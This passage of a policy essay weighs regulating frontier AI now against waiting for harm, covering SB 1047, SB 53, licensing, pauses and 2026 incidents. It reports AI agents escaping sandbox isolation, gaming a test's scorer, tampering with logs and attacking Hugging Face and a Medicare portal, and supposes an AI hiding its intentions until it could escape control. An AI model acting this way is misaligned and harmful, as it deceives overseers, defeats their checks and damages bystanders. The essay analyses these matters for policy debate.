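Mowshowitz grants most of the ratchet argument. In his survey of reactions to the 2023 executive order, he wrote that regulatory ratchets do happen, often slowly, and are strangling much of civilisation. He would side with the critics on almost any other issue, but on AI he weighs the cost of regulation against the possible death of everyone on the planet. He also observed that some critics were applying the argument even to the order's requests for reports, an objection that would rule out any regulation regardless of its content.

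The record so far is mixed. California's SB 53 is weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it left out SB 1047's requirements for annual outside audits, safety procedures before training, a shutdown capability and incident reports within 72 hours, as well as penalties set as a percentage of computing cost. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators dropped annual audits from a draft of SB 53. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. But SB 1047 never became law, so legislators asked for less the second time without withdrawing an existing rule. The 2023 executive order is a better counterexample, since Trump revoked it after 15 months. But a president can revoke an order in a day, while a legislature has to repeal a statute. Illinois has also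 since adopted the audits that California dropped.

*Radical Optionality* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the government avoids overregulation in the short term while building its ability to regulate competently later. This should suit people mainly worried about acting on too little knowledge, but it will not reassure anyone who believes in the ratchet, because a government office ready to regulate is the kind of apparatus they expect to grow.

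### Who would bear the cost?

Regulatory capture occurs when established firms shape rules to their own advantage. Krishnan raised this worry in 2023, when he wrote that regulation would give incumbents a moat, but he did not return to it in his reply to Alexander. Regulation can protect incumbents because much compliance work costs about the same whatever the company's size, so it burdens small companies most. Alexander's $25 million of testing is 0.1 per cent of a $25 billion training run, but it would be 25 per cent of a $100 million one.

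SB 1047 would have begun to apply at that size. As Aaronson summarised the bill, a developer spending more than $100 million to train a model would have had to notify the government and submit a safety plan. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable precautions. Aaronson said the whole point of the threshold was to leave startups alone. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called the bill a "light touch and measured first step" in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). But Dean Ball called it sweeping in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), and pointed to less discussed provisions that would have made data centres verify their customers and created an auditing industry with its own regulator.

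OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, while xAI and eventually Anthropic supported it. Alexander (2024), in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, wrote that this proved the talk of regulatory capture "exactly wrong". It is strong evidence against the idea that the big companies wrote the bill for themselves, but weaker evidence about the bill's effects, because a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals more. Seth Finkelstein, one of Aaronson's commenters, argued that even a company below the bill's threshold might spend a fortune on lawyers to prove that it was exempt.

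SB 1047 could also have hurt startups indirectly. Under the bill, a developer would have stayed responsible for its model after other people fine-tuned it (trained it further), if they spent less than $10 million doing so. Another commenter, Nick Moran, thought this would effectively outlaw releasing the weights of large models, since no developer can test every modification. Aaronson replied that in a dangerous enough case this was the intention. He argued that if anyone can remove a model's safeguards in a day and use it to start a pandemic, the developer should not have published the weights. But many small companies build on free models that large ones release, and a threshold based on training costs would not protect them if those releases stopped.

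Governor Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, objecting that the bill covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Alexander doubted that anyone actually held this view. The performance of o1-mini, released that same month, makes it more reasonable than Alexander allowed.

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the regulation debate, propose an "automatability trigger" that would help smaller companies. A law with this trigger would take effect only once AI systems could do most of the compliance work cheaply. That would cut the cost of running tests and writing reports, but it would do little to reduce delays if engineers still had to wait for a person to approve the result.

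### Licensing in practice

A licensing scheme makes developers wait for approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that drug-style approval would fit frontier models badly if a government simply copied it, because the product is hard to define, nobody can estimate how likely the harms are, the risks can spread from one system to another, and many different actors help build and use a model. They think better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could ease some of these problems.

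The United States came close to licensing AI models in the summer of 2026 without passing a law. On June 2 the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting both models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks.

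Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Altman, who had asked Congress for a licensing agency three years earlier, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The White House said it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

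Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA must follow an established process and decide on technical grounds, but nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe. The episode directly hurt two of the largest developers and their customers, not startups. It supports Krishnan's fear that regulation will ratchet up, since a voluntary scheme became nearly compulsory in ten days.

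The episode is harder to use as an argument for waiting, because the companies were not free to release their models even though Congress had passed no frontier AI law. Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, wants Congress to write a statute with clear criteria and limits on the government's power. The episode also doesn't support Alexander's hope that small rules now will prevent bigger ones later, since SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when the Commerce Department acted.

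## Is it safe to wait until harm appears?

Krishnan would rather governments wait for a failure and then fix its cause, as regulators did after the flash crash. This is safe only if people notice the early harms, trace them to AI and recover from them, and lawmakers respond before something worse happens. If each of those four conditions independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 66 per cent. If any of them fails, governments can't rely on waiting to prevent a catastrophe, although one may not occur.

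Several of the nine factors in Krishnan's 2022 essay bear on these conditions, though he doesn't make the connection. A deceptive AI could stop people from noticing harm, an uncontrollable one could do damage that nobody can repair, and one that develops very fast would leave lawmakers no time to act. Krishnan wrote that if an AI couldn't deceive people, they could see its intentions and switch it off. He thought they might cope even with a deceptive AI if they had enough time to test and change it.

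### Why Krishnan expects enough time

In *The AI vibe shift*, Krishnan gives three reasons for expecting society to have time to adjust. First, people have always adapted to new technology, and they do so at human speed. Second, AI can't instantly fix a problem, because there are no "AI shaped holes in the world", as his friend Matt Clifford puts it. Third, growth runs into limits such as energy, materials and coordination, even if nobody can predict which will matter. He adds that companies adopting AI have met the same organisational inertia as in earlier digital projects, and that a new data centre may need ten times the investment for a linear gain in performance.

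Krishnan's 2022 essay also treats self-improvement and speed as separate factors, so an AI might improve itself slowly enough for people to keep up. His doubt about self-improvement without human help has held up so far. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human intervention, but may be able to soon. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had written that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

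Krishnan also relies on developers' incentive to make their products safe. He points out that nobody would drive a fast car that sometimes blew up. This incentive works best when the buyer is also the person the product hurts, since a buyer can refuse a dangerous car. Bystanders have no such choice, and a developer loses sales over harm to them only if its customers care about that harm.

Krishnan's historical evidence starts with a 1955 warning by the mathematician John von Neumann that the world was becoming too small and unstable for its weapons. Seventy years later, there are about three times as many people, they are much richer, and deaths from wars between states have declined. Krishnan concludes that advanced technology doesn't inevitably lead to catastrophe. He is right, but this is weak evidence about whether to regulate. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock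 point out that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. The world survived the technology that worried von Neumann while governments tightly controlled who could have it.

Krishnan also noted in 2025 that companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek had released models trained with more than 10^25 operations, many with little safety training, and that no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" had followed. This is evidence against predictions that models of that size would cause a disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about the more capable models that came later.

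### What if the first serious harm is irreversible?

Safety advocates reply that people may not get a second chance. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says the driver has to stop, not just slow to 50, because the driver doesn't know where the edge is.

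The comparison to driving toward a cliff assumes that no smaller harms will come before a catastrophe. Krishnan expects smaller harms to come first and people to change course in response. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether small accidents will come before a large one, and whether they will resemble it closely enough for people to learn from them.

Waiting may not be safe, because an AI that wanted to escape human control, and was clever enough to plan for it, would do better to behave well until it was sure of succeeding. The accidents people saw would then come from weaker or clumsier systems, and fixing their causes might do nothing about the AI that was hiding its intentions. In 2022, Krishnan answered partly that people treat each other as honest even though they know others can lie. But people have centuries of experience with how humans lie and what stops them.

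Winter and Bullock accept that even a small chance of extinction could in theory outweigh a large and likely benefit. They don't think this settles what governments should do, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it, and because powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

### Waiting for evidence, or preparing for it

Dean Ball made a more detailed case for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, which he wrote for his newsletter Hyperdimensional while California was debating SB 1047. He thought legislators should wait for a clearer demonstration of the potential for catastrophe, and he said he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if one came soon. They could then base a bill on real evidence, and Congress might act instead of one state.

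Ball argued that anyone who thinks it would be too late to regulate after harm appears has to believe three things at once. The first is that models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause catastrophes, which SB 1047 measured as $500 million in damage or similar. The second is that those models will be out of control, because someone publishes their weights, their developer secures them poorly, or a malicious group builds its own. The third is that governments will remain indifferent throughout, for perhaps 6 to 18 months.

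Krishnan found the leap the most believable of the three, since the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. But he didn't believe governments would be indifferent. During the pandemic they had taken control of much of daily life within weeks, and he thought the Defense Production Act would let the US government seize a laboratory's computers "and even the office furniture".

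However, the last condition is too strict a test for Ball's opponents, because waiting can also fail if governments care a great deal but act too late, or act quickly but badly. Also, when Ball considered whether companies would control their unreleased models, he looked mostly at how well companies catch customers who misuse models, not at what the models might do inside the company.

When Ball spoke to Wiblin in September 2025, he took seriously the possibility that superintelligence was coming soon, but still thought most proposals for governing it were premature. He preferred private governance and several layers of technical defence.

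Winter and Bullock agree with much of this but want governments to use the wait to prepare. They assume four things: AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do, a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and a government needs years to become competent at providing it. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take time. They think a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably miss the chance to respond proportionately.

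They share Krishnan's doubts about predicting technology. They cite, among other examples, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. But they would spend nearly unlimited public money on preparation, even on a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. This conflicts with Krishnan's preference for rules with a directly visible return, because nobody sees the return on preparation until an emergency. It conflicts less with his worry about friction, since taxpayers would bear most of the cost and developers very little.

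### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well they can find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. They also tried to tamper with the logs. According to METR's full report, about 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

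The harm was survivable, which supports waiting, and it was also informative. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and produced a detailed account, which nobody could have written in 2023, of how supposedly isolated agents had cooperated.

People were slower to notice the problem and trace it to its source. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI detected this only after the attack. According to The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization*, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission a month earlier but took no decisive action. An early warning like this is useful only if the people who see it act on it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI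 learned it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face about revoking credentials that had already been revoked.

The incident also weakens two of Krishnan's reasons for expecting enough time. Slow adoption by businesses gives society time to adjust to harms from using AI, but these agents did damage before OpenAI had any customers for the model. Hugging Face also had not chosen to buy the product that hurt it, so it was the bystander, not the driver. Krishnan does not appear to have commented publicly on the attack.

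A use-based rule would probably have missed it too, since nobody was using the model for hiring, medicine or anything else such a rule would name. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue that the law should cover how companies develop and test models, because the failure happened before any outsider had access.

Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, disagrees and thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient, as Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*. Breaking into someone's computers is already illegal, whatever tool the attacker uses. But hacking laws usually depend on what a person intended, and it seems that no person intended this attack. Other existing laws may fit better. California sued OpenAI under existing law in November, four months after the attack, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate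 safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Lawmakers can see a harm and still not know what to do about it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. This should worry people who want to wait for evidence, because they are relying on governments to interpret that evidence correctly.

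Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

For roughly three months, then, a government prepared to respond to harm had nothing to respond to. This is a serious problem for a policy of waiting, which depends on companies reporting what went wrong. A duty to report has to exist before the incident, so waiting may require at least one precautionary rule to work. Krishnan accepts transparency rules, which leaves room for such a rule. State laws wouldn't entirely close the gap, however. New York, for example, requires companies to tell its own officials within 72 hours, but not Australia's.

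There may be many more early warnings than the public has heard about. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong.

### How quickly can the law respond?

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face, but its audits don't begin until 2028. In that gap of at least 17 months, the computation used to train frontier models would grow about tenfold at the rate Epoch AI estimates. Ball thought waiting would fail only if governments stayed indifferent for 6 to 18 months. Illinois passed a law, but the wait for its audits is still close to the top of that range.

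The federal government acted much faster in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models. Ball was right that Washington wouldn't stand by. But in acting quickly, it made the kind of mistakes Winter and Bullock expect from an unprepared government. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the administration had made companies limit the cybersecurity abilities of American models as a condition of releasing them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company couldn't use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones.

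This, like the encryption limits of the 1990s, is good evidence for Krishnan's view that rules go wrong when officials can't foresee their effects. But it isn't a reason to do nothing until an emergency, because officials are especially likely to write such rules in an emergency.

### Would a pause help?

In 2022, before the open letter on pausing AI development, Krishnan rejected the idea of stopping it. "I think the only way forward is through," he wrote, adding that there should be no "Butlerian jihad", the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He doubted that anyone could make credible engineering claims in the abstract about aligning an autonomous, intelligent system. He expected people to teach such systems instead, much as they raise a child.

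The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly warns that alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want, would stall during a pause, and that false but plausible theories would become orthodoxy because there would be no new evidence to refute them. How far this happens depends largely on what is paused. If only the training of more capable models stopped, researchers could still experiment on existing ones, and the July attack suggests that they had plenty left to learn about those.

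In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing early. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

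Advocates also argue that a pause can't start the moment someone decides it is necessary, and that governments would find a second pause easier after managing a first. But if the first pause seemed pointless afterwards, the next could be harder to get, much as lockdowns lost support after the first months of the pandemic.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland's group estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the delay.

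Both can be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's place in the race and Lifland was describing when dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so the run can start later with better methods. Its competitors didn't stop either. The estimate is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of a coordinated pause, in which every leading developer would stop both training and research. A six-week pause of that kind would delay dangerous capabilities by about six weeks, minus whatever time developers could make up afterwards with the chips and ideas they had accumulated.

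A waiting period seems to slow AI progress more than delaying a training run does. The legal speed limit that Amodei wants would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version postponed it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. It is still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from one group's model of how AI might speed up its own development, a process Krishnan doubts will run without human help.

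No company has much reason to stop alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, though they didn't ask for a pause itself. Winter and Bullock recommend something similar. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation. An agreement with China would be harder, because each side would need a way to check that the other had stopped.
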